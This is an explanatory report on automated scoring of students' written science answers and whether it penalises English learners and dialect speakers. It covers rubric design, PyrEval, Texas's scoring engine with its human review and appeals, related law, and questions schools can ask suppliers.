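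A machine can fail to credit an unusual explanation even when the rubric accepts it. Answering a question about gas particles in a chamber, one student wrote that when you blow into a balloon, "the balloon grows bigger in all directions", and asked why this case should be any different. The rubric allowed credit for using a model in this way, and the human scorers gave it, but the machine did not. The machine did credit the same answer for describing how particles move, probably because of the words "in all directions", although the student never mentioned particles. It scored answers mainly by the words and phrases they contained, so it could not connect "this case" to the chamber. A current language model might well make the connection, but somebody would have to check.

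Kaldaras and Haudek suggest rewriting one rule in the sugar rubric. Some students gave good reasons but didn't clearly say whose argument was stronger, so their claims counted as vague under the rubric. Under the original rule, a vague claim earned 1 point with either a reason or a criticism, and 2 points with both. Under the proposed rule, a vague claim with either or both would earn 2 points.

The revised rule was meant to separate score levels that hardly differed in what students could do, but it would also help students who leave the reader to draw the conclusion. It might also improve agreement between machine and human scores, because the machine often scored vague claims as clear ones and gave a 2 where people had given a 1. Under the revised rule, 2 would be the right score for those answers. The researchers did not test this rule.

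### Separate lines in a prompt

A developer who uses a prompted language model can split the rubric without training a model. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, tried this with GPT-4o and 20 handwritten answers to a university physics problem. For ten answers, the model and four instructors rated six skills from 0 to 3 across the whole solution. For the other ten, they used a checklist that gave points for particular steps. Scoring was more consistent with the checklist, although this may be partly because the two sets of answers differed. Agreement was lower on partly correct answers than on strong or weak ones. Tang and colleagues did not compare groups of students.

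A scoring model may not judge each quality separately, even when the prompt lists them on separate lines. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined 25 small open models as they scored writing from a Taiwanese test of English. The researchers took good answers and had another model damage one quality, such as grammar. They then adjusted the scoring model's internal numbers in the direction associated with good grammar, and separately in the direction associated with another quality, such as vocabulary. Adjusting for the damaged quality moved the score only slightly more than adjusting for the other one, with a difference of about 2% of the effect.

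These models were not trained to follow instructions, and the leading models of late 2026 are far larger. Grammar and vocabulary are also more similar to each other than either is to physics. Even so, a developer who asks for separate science and language scores should check that making an answer's language worse does not change its science score.

### PyrEval and scoring by ideas

PyrEval, the program that gave eighth-graders feedback on their roller-coaster essays, has no line for language at all. It looks for six ideas:

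- Potential energy falls as kinetic energy rises, and the reverse.
- The first drop must be higher than the hill that follows.
- Energy can't be created or destroyed, only transformed.
- More mass means more energy.
- Without friction, total energy stays the same.
- Greater height means more potential energy.

The developers prepared a small set of reference essays, using earlier students' work from the two school districts that would use the program. Science teachers from both districts helped. The program splits a new essay into sentences or parts of sentences and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers much like the embeddings in other scoring models. It compares this vector, a, with the vector b for a reference sentence:

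similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the products. The bottom line removes the effect of how large the numbers are overall. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. PyrEval ignores results below 0.5. Each idea it finds earns one point, and the student sees a tick beside those ideas and a question mark beside the rest.

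Kim and colleagues tested whether nonstandard English affected the results. Of 307 first drafts, 122 contained at least one nonstandard feature. In these, two researchers marked by hand every sentence that had both a nonstandard feature and one of the six ideas. In 105 of these essays, PyrEval matched all the marked sentences to the same ideas as the researchers had. In 16 of the other 17, it found the idea in a different sentence of the same essay, so the student lost no credit.

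The remaining student wrote that "the law conservation of energy" rules out any gain or loss of energy in a closed system. The sentence scored 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5, and earned no credit. Adding the missing "of" after "law" might have raised the score to 0.5, or might have made no difference. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the lack of credit to the threshold, and conclude that PyrEval penalised nobody for nonstandard features. The program did credit another student who wrote that "no energy is lost or gain", so grammatical errors don't always prevent a match.

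Nobody tested the claim directly by correcting the grammar and scoring the essays again. Siedahmed and colleagues did something similar with their maths answers and found that small changes in the number of dialect features made no difference to GPT-4o's scores. PyrEval's developers could run this test on essays they already have.

The manual check has other limits. The researchers looked for ideas that the program had missed, not for credit it had given wrongly. They did not check the 185 essays without nonstandard features this way, so there is no baseline error rate for comparison. The most frequent nonstandard features included missing apostrophes and "then" for "than", which are mistakes that many fluent writers make. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the program handles a sentence like "the particles be moving faster".

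After feedback, students' average score rose from 4.44 to 5.20 out of 6, and essays with nonstandard features improved about as much as the others. PyrEval itself produced these scores, so a student could gain a point by adding a textbook sentence that turned a question mark into a tick, without understanding energy any better. The developers of HASbot, another feedback program, avoided this problem by giving 343 students a separate test before and after a unit on fresh water. Lee and colleagues report that using HASbot contributed to higher scores on that test, after allowing for whether students were English learners.

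PyrEval is still a promising design because its reference essays drew on the writing of students like those it would score. Kim and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 study by Liu and colleagues, in which a machine scored English learners' explanations more harshly than people did. Liu and colleagues suggested that students could lose a point for using a synonym that was rare in the training answers.

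Scoring by ideas gives students more freedom in wording but still holds them to the same norms of reasoning. All six ideas come from the lesson, so a student would earn no credit for arguing from how a real roller coaster feels. PyrEval also works less well on long sentences, so students saw an on-screen reminder to keep each sentence under 25 words. This is a mild version of the constraints that Zhai and colleagues had considered for drawings.

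### Answers in more than one language

*Advancing Formative Assessment* (2025) describes two projects in the southern United States that let second- and third-graders explain science words aloud in English, Spanish or both. A speech recogniser turned the answers into text, and a trained model scored each one 0, 1 or 2. Agreement between the model and human scorers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, reached 0.78 for definitions and 0.68 for sentences using the word. Agreement between two human scorers reached about 0.9 and 0.8, respectively.

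The speech recogniser got roughly 38% of the words wrong. Young children's voices and noisy classrooms caused some of the errors, and the researchers expect worse results for children who are speaking a second language or mixing two. Transcription errors can therefore remove scientific content from an answer before the scoring model receives it. Letting children speak removes the burden of writing but adds a new source of error, which an audit of the scoring model alone would miss.

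Allowing Spanish also doesn't guarantee credit for it. The rubric gives 0 for a literal Spanish translation, such as "evaporación" for "evaporation". That is defensible, since the translation doesn't show that the child knows what the word means. The grammar rule for sentences is harder to defend. A definition can earn full marks with grammatical mistakes that don't obscure its meaning, but a sentence has to be generally grammatical to earn a 2. A machine scorer trained on those marks will learn to apply that rule, however many languages it can process.

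The researchers wrote a separate rubric for the knowledge children brought from home. It has ten categories, including family, community and familiar objects. People found at least one category in 55.9% of answers in one project and 66.5% in the other. Children mentioned family more often in Spanish (24.7%) than in English (13.3%). Some explained "mass" as dough, because the Spanish word *masa* means both. Others connected "temperature" with being ill, which the researchers link to the pandemic.

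Only people have used this second rubric, though the researchers want to train a machine to apply it. The machine's agreement figures come entirely from the 0-to-2 rubric. The second rubric is also better suited to reporting than to awarding points. Dough is a correct meaning of *masa* but a wrong answer about mass. A teacher who learns why the child said it can quickly explain the difference, but a score of 0 doesn't show the reason.

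Multilingual scoring is clearly feasible for older students. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024) used a multilingual language model to score answers from an international reading assessment. Average kappa across languages and countries was 0.755, though it varied widely between questions. These figures don't show how well the model would score science answers or answers that switch language halfway through.

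### Drawings and culturally responsive questions

A drawing can show some things more precisely than a sentence. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, a student can write that a force acts on a particle without saying how strong it is or which way it points, but an arrow shows both. Drawing could help a student who understands the physics but lacks the words to explain it.

Developers have tested machine scoring of drawings. Zhai and colleagues reported good agreement but could not compare groups of students, and Li and colleagues found low agreement on drawings by English learners. *Enhancing Automated Grading in Science Education through LLM-Driven Causal Reasoning* (2025) proposes a system that analyzes drawings and text together and corrects for irrelevant features such as neat handwriting and answer length. These corrections are useful, but they don't establish that the system treats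 language groups alike.

Culturally responsive questions change the setting of the task so that students can use what they know from home. A question on diffusion might be about hibiscus tea and ask what the particles are doing. The student from the earlier example would no longer have to guess that the answer needed more than the tea. *Generative AI for Culturally Responsive Assessment in Science* (Nyaaba, Zhai and Faison, 2024) describes a tool, built on OpenAI's platform, that writes science questions around a group's language, Indigenous knowledge, ethnicity or religion but does not score the answers.

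In 2021, Zhai's *Does AI Have a Bias?* set out a plan to test the scoring too. Students in a district where almost half come from groups underrepresented in science would answer two sets of questions with different cultural features. The study would then train models on 500 scored answers to test whether a question's cultural features affect machine scoring more than human scoring. The plan includes no results, so it is not evidence for or against such an effect.

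### One rubric line, before and after

Consider the question about red dye in hot and cold water, with an invented rubric line worth one point:

**Before:** "Explains in scientific terms that particles move faster in hotter water."

Under the revised rubric, an answer earns credit if it makes clear that tiny pieces of water or dye move faster in hotter water. Students can use any word for the pieces, write in Spanish or any dialect, spell words in any way, and use comparisons that show the movement. Answers that describe only the colour do not earn credit.

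| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Water and dye particles move faster at higher temperatures." | 1 | 1 |
| "When the water hot, the water and dye particles be moving faster." | 1, if the scorer ignores grammar | 1 |
| "Hot water makes the tiny bits of water and colour jump around more." | 0 | 1 |
| "The bits in the hot cup are like kids at recess. In the cold cup they're like kids in line." | 0 | 1 |
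| "Las partículas se mueven más rápido en el agua caliente." | 0 | 1 |
| "It's like my grandmother's hibiscus tea. She uses hot water because the red comes out quicker." | 0 | 0 |
| "The particles make the hot water more red." | 0 | 0 |

The revised line still requires the idea of moving particles, so the tea answer earns no credit, and neither does the last answer, despite its technical term. A separate code, worth no points, could show the teacher that the student who wrote about tea had noticed a real pattern.

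Rewriting a rubric line has no effect on a trained scorer until people rescore its training answers. Suppose 150 of 3,000 training answers express the idea in everyday words and received a 0 under the old line. If the developer changes the rubric but keeps the old scores, the machine will still learn to give such answers a 0. A prompted model can use the new line immediately but may apply it badly. In either case, the developer needs freshly scored answers of each newly accepted kind to check whether the machine scores them correctly.

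A model trained on correct scores may still score some answers wrongly. In *Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring of Written Scientific Explanations in Chinese* (2025), researchers trained ChatGPT on answers to seven science questions. It tended to overrate weak answers written in complex sentences and underrate strong answers that used simple causal reasoning. The answer about tiny bits jumping around is a strong answer with simple reasoning, so a developer should check such answers separately after revising the rubric.

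### Whether broader rubrics cost accuracy

One objection to these changes is that machine scores agree less with human scores when more kinds of answer can be right. Evidence for this includes the lower agreement that Haudek and Zhai found on more complex and diverse tasks. In the international reading assessment, agreement fell as the wording of answers became more varied. Kaldaras and Haudek found that their machines did worst on elements that people had to interpret.

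Some of the lower agreement comes from a shortage of examples. Haudek and Zhai trained each model on 361 answers, so when a task allows many kinds of answer, the model sees few of each. But lower agreement can also come with fairer scores. Suppose 30 of 100 answers give a correct explanation in the usual form and 10 give one in another form. Under a narrow rubric, people and the machine both give those 10 a 0, and agreement is perfect. Under a broader rubric, people credit all 40, while the machine credits the usual 30 and six of the others. Agreement drops to 96%, but six more students get the point they deserve.

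The four students whom the machine misses are a reason to improve it, or to have people read unusual answers, rather than to bring back the narrow rubric. Agreement between human scorers is a better test of the rubric. If two trained scorers can't apply a broader rubric line consistently, it is probably too vague, and a list of accepted and rejected examples may help. The revised line on red dye is both broader and more explicit than the original.

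The other objection is that a broader rubric changes what the test measures. If the course set out to teach the word "particles", accepting "tiny bits" does change that, but the rubric could then score vocabulary separately. Accepting answers in Spanish doesn't change what the test measures unless the test is supposed to measure English.

Culturally tailored questions make scores harder to compare. If one class explains diffusion through tea and another through dye, the two questions may differ in difficulty, and a difference in scores could come from the questions. A teacher planning tomorrow's lesson can tolerate this uncertainty, but a state that compares schools would first have to give both questions to similar students and adjust for any difference in difficulty. It would also need to train or check the machine on each version.

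## Human review, disclosure and rules for scoring systems in use

Texas publishes enough about its scoring engine to show how much of the engine's work people check. The engine scores short written answers on the English versions of the state's science tests for grades 5 and 8 and for Biology, along with answers in other subjects. The Texas Tribune reported that it was expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year across all subjects.

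The detailed figures come from the spring 2024 reading and writing tests. The Texas Education Agency lists its published studies on its *Technical Digest* page, but the page does not include the agency's separate report on science.

### Which answers people read

The Texas Education Agency reported that the engine alone scored 71.8% of the 9.7 million reading and writing answers, and people scored the rest. Texas sent human scorers a random sample of about a tenth of all answers, plus those the engine flagged as unusual or scored with low confidence.

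A separate formula calculates this confidence. Developers take answers that both the engine and people have scored, and fit the formula to predict whether the two scores match:

confidence = Φ(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x values are outputs of the scoring models, a and the b values are fitted numbers, and Φ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Texas sends the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence to people. It also retrains the engine on answers from the live test and rescores every answer. An answer goes to a person if its confidence is low under either version of the engine, so low confidence sent about 16% of answers to people instead of 10%.

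The human scorers don't see the engine's score, so it can't influence theirs. A teacher who corrects a chatbot's suggested scores lacks this protection.

The engine uses measures of grammar, spelling and sentence quality as well as meaning. The first three make sense for an essay, but none of them is in the science rubric about mouse fur. The agency describes them as features of the engine in general, so it's unclear whether the science models use them.

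### Answers in Spanish

Texas offers Spanish versions of the tests only up to grade 5, and people score every answer on them. Older students have only the English versions. On the English reading and writing tests, the engine gave a 0 to any answer that was longer than 30 characters and mainly in Spanish, and no person reviewed it. This happened to about 0.1% of short answers.

The rules for science are less clear. In its general description of the process, which covers science, the Texas Education Agency lists writing in another language among the reasons for flagging an answer and says that flagged answers go to people. But human scorers on the reading and writing tests also have a code for answers in the wrong language, so a correct science explanation in Spanish might still get no credit after human review.

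Answers with unfamiliar vocabulary go to expert scorers. The experts gave a 0 to nearly all of them, and the agency has suggested it might stop sending them. That would save time, but on one third-grade reading question about 1% of 12,618 such answers earned a point, so roughly a hundred children would have lost a point without the check. These are also the answers the engine is least trained to score.

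### Comparisons between groups

Texas compares machine and human scores for male, female, Black, Latino, White and economically disadvantaged students, and for English learners, whom it calls emergent bilingual. The table covers the eight reading questions worth up to two points, the same maximum as the science questions. The last column shows how many standard deviations the engine's average score was above the human average.

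| Students | Two people agreed | Engine and people agreed | Engine's average higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 75.5% | 78.8% | 0.02 |
| Latino | 75.6% | 78.4% | 0.02 |
| White | 75.7% | 78.1% | 0.04 |
| English learners | 75.6% | 78.4% | 0.02 |

The differences between groups are tiny, and the samples are large, with thousands of answers from English learners to each question. This is good evidence that the engine added little to the average gaps on these questions. Exact agreement missed the agency's target on one of the eight questions for English learners and on one for boys.

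The comparison doesn't separate answers by human score, so it could miss a penalty that affects only strong answers from English learners. It also leaves out Asian American and Native American students.

### What the checks miss

On the same eight questions, the engine's score differed from the human score for about 21% of the randomly chosen answers and 39% of the low-confidence ones, so the confidence formula does find answers that are hard for the engine to score.

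Human review doesn't catch most of the disagreements between the engine and human scorers. Based on the agency's counts, the engine and a person would disagree on about 21 of every 100 answers. The low-confidence route sends about seven of those to a person and the random check sends another two, leaving about 12 with the machine's score. Many of those 12 must be matters of judgement, because two people also disagreed on about 24% of answers.

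Human review is less likely to catch a wrong score when the scoring engine reports high confidence in it. Suppose a science engine scores 60 correct answers with unfamiliar wording too low. It reports low confidence in 20 of these scores and high confidence in the other 40, perhaps because nearly every training answer without the word "particles" earned a 0. If the 20 low-confidence scores go to human scorers who are fair, they will be corrected. A random check of one in ten of the remaining answers will catch about four of the 40 errors, leaving about 36 students with the wrong score.

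The random check is still valuable, because the developer can infer from those four errors that there are probably about 40 in total. The developer can then collect more answers of that kind and retrain the engine.

Neither check detects a bias that human scorers and the engine share. If most scorers give the roller-coaster answer with missing verb endings 1 point instead of 2, the engine will learn to do the same. The confidence formula will correctly predict that a person would agree, so the answer is unlikely to be sent to one. If the random check selects it, the scorer will probably also give it a 1, and the audit will count the matching scores as a success.

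### Appeals

A parent or school district in Texas can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The district submits the request and pays $50 if the score doesn't improve, according to *Reporting Events*, a guide for the state's testing coordinators.

*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Longview News-Journal, 2025) reported that about a third of the scores went up when Dallas requested rescores for thousands of tests. At that rate, a district pays $100 per improved score, because it pays for two unsuccessful requests for each successful one. Dallas chose which essays to send, so the result doesn't mean that a third of all machine scores are too low. Some scores would also have changed if both the original scorer and the rescorer had been human.

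School districts challenged the use of computer scoring in a 2024 lawsuit against the state's education commissioner. The court ruled against them in July 2025.

A corrected score does not always mean the engine made an error. In one annual review, experts rescored very short typed entries, such as a number or a word, and raised the scores of about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. The agency told The Texas Tribune that the engine had graded none of those entries.

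Appeals help only when somebody suspects a mistake. Since spring 2026, Texas districts have been able to download students' written answers by class, school or district, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment Program Updates for the 2025–2026 School Year* (2025). A district could check these files for low-scoring answers that contain correct science, rather than wait for a parent to complain. It would still need a fair reader, because an appeal to a scorer with the same bias would fail.

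Since December 2025, Texas has also had people rescore reading and language arts essays without a request when a student is one point short of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The policy does not cover science.

### Using the machine to check people

In human review, the human score is normally treated as correct when it differs from the machine score. Researchers have also used these disagreements to look for human scoring errors.

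*Analyzing Students' Written Arguments by Combining Qualitative and Computational Approaches* describes a test of machine scoring on 146 discussion sections from university biology lab reports, averaging about 500 words each. People had scored the quality of each argument from 1 to 4. The researchers trained a model on some of the reports and had it score the rest, repeating this with different divisions of the data. Agreement between the model's scores and the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.645.

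The model consistently disagreed with human scorers on nine reports. More than a year later, the researchers mixed these with 21 randomly chosen reports and gave all 30 to three of the original scorers, who didn't know the earlier scores or the model's predictions. According to the paper's text, the scorers moved four of the nine scores towards the model's, but the accompanying table shows five.

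The scorers had originally given one of these reports a 1 because it opened with a circular claim, that a strain of bacteria with a higher mutation rate mutated more. But near the end, the student noted that this strain grew worse than expected on one type of plate and suggested that a harmful mutation might be the reason. The scorers had given this little or no weight the first time. They raised the score to 2.5, close to the model's 3.0.

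The researchers don't say how many of the 21 random reports changed score. Without that number, nobody can tell how far the model had found real mistakes and how far people score differently after a year. The method is still sensible and takes little work, as it directed attention to nine reports out of 146.

In *Distributing epistemic functions and tasks*, Kubsch, Krist and Rosenberg (2023) propose a framework for dividing research into tasks and deciding whether a trained researcher or an algorithm should do each one. They would rather use a machine to challenge human analysis than to copy it. One benefit, according to the summary of their argument in *Ethical Dilemmas in Current Uses of AI in Science Education*, is that people get a chance to identify and address their own biases.

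Whether a model can help people find bias in their own scoring depends on how it learned. The lab-report model learned from human scores, so it could find reports whose scores departed from the scorers' usual standard. If the scorers had marked down every report in a particular dialect, the model would have learned to do the same and would not have flagged those scores. The unsupervised methods that Kubsch and his co-authors prefer don't learn from scores, so people could use them to check whether answers with similar ideas had received different scores.

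### Professional standards and American law

The main American professional guide is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists. When a test includes constructed responses, the guide calls for evidence that the scores are valid for relevant subgroups. For automated scoring, it also calls for developers to document the basis for the method and what answers look like at each score level. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable difference between groups.

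The federal Every Student Succeeds Act requires state tests to be consistent with recognised professional standards, though the standards themselves are not law. The act also requires states to report results separately by race and English learner status. Those reports show score gaps but not scoring errors, so a state can publish them without revealing how its machine and human scores compare for each group. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded schools, but doesn't prescribe an audit for scoring software.

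Texas lawmakers considered more specific rules in 2025. One bill would have allowed machine scoring only if developers trained the system on representative answers, including those of English learners, disadvantaged students and students in special education. Another would have given parents notice of machine scoring and a free human rescore if their child failed. According to BillTrack50 (2025), a third bill, which died in September 2025, would have banned AI scoring of written answers.

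The law that did pass, House Bill 8, replaces the state's tests from the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the question types on the new tests, and the only written answer is one essay in the end-of-year reading and language arts test. Texas will stop machine-scoring written science answers because its new science tests will not include any. This removes the risk of a biased scoring engine, but students will also lose the chance to explain science in their own words on these tests.

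### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, at every level of education. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and tell users how accurate the systems are. They must design the systems so that people can oversee them and override their output. The people overseeing a system should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

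The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for educational systems. Schools in the EU should ask a supplier which date it is working to.

### What a school can ask a supplier

A school doesn't need a legal right to ask for information before it buys a system. Its questions could build on Cheuk's call for standard documentation:

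- Which students wrote the training answers, and how many top-scoring answers came from English learners?
- Who scored those answers, and how did the supplier check whether grammar or dialect affected the scores?
- Among answers that people gave the same score, how often does the machine score each group too low, and how many answers is that figure based on?
- Do the results cover science questions like the school's own, or only essays?
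- Which answers go to a person, does that person see the machine's score, and how often does the score change?
- What happens to an answer in another language, or in two languages?
- Which version of the model did the supplier test, and will it repeat the tests after an update?
- Can teachers see the original answers and correct a score without paying a fee?

The school can also run a small test of its own. Teachers could write 20 correct answers to a question and some half-right ones, rewrite each in the kinds of English their students use, and submit both versions. Someone who knows each variety should check the rewriting. A test this small can't prove that a system is fair, but if the machine repeatedly gives the rewritten version a lower score, the school can show the supplier a specific fault.
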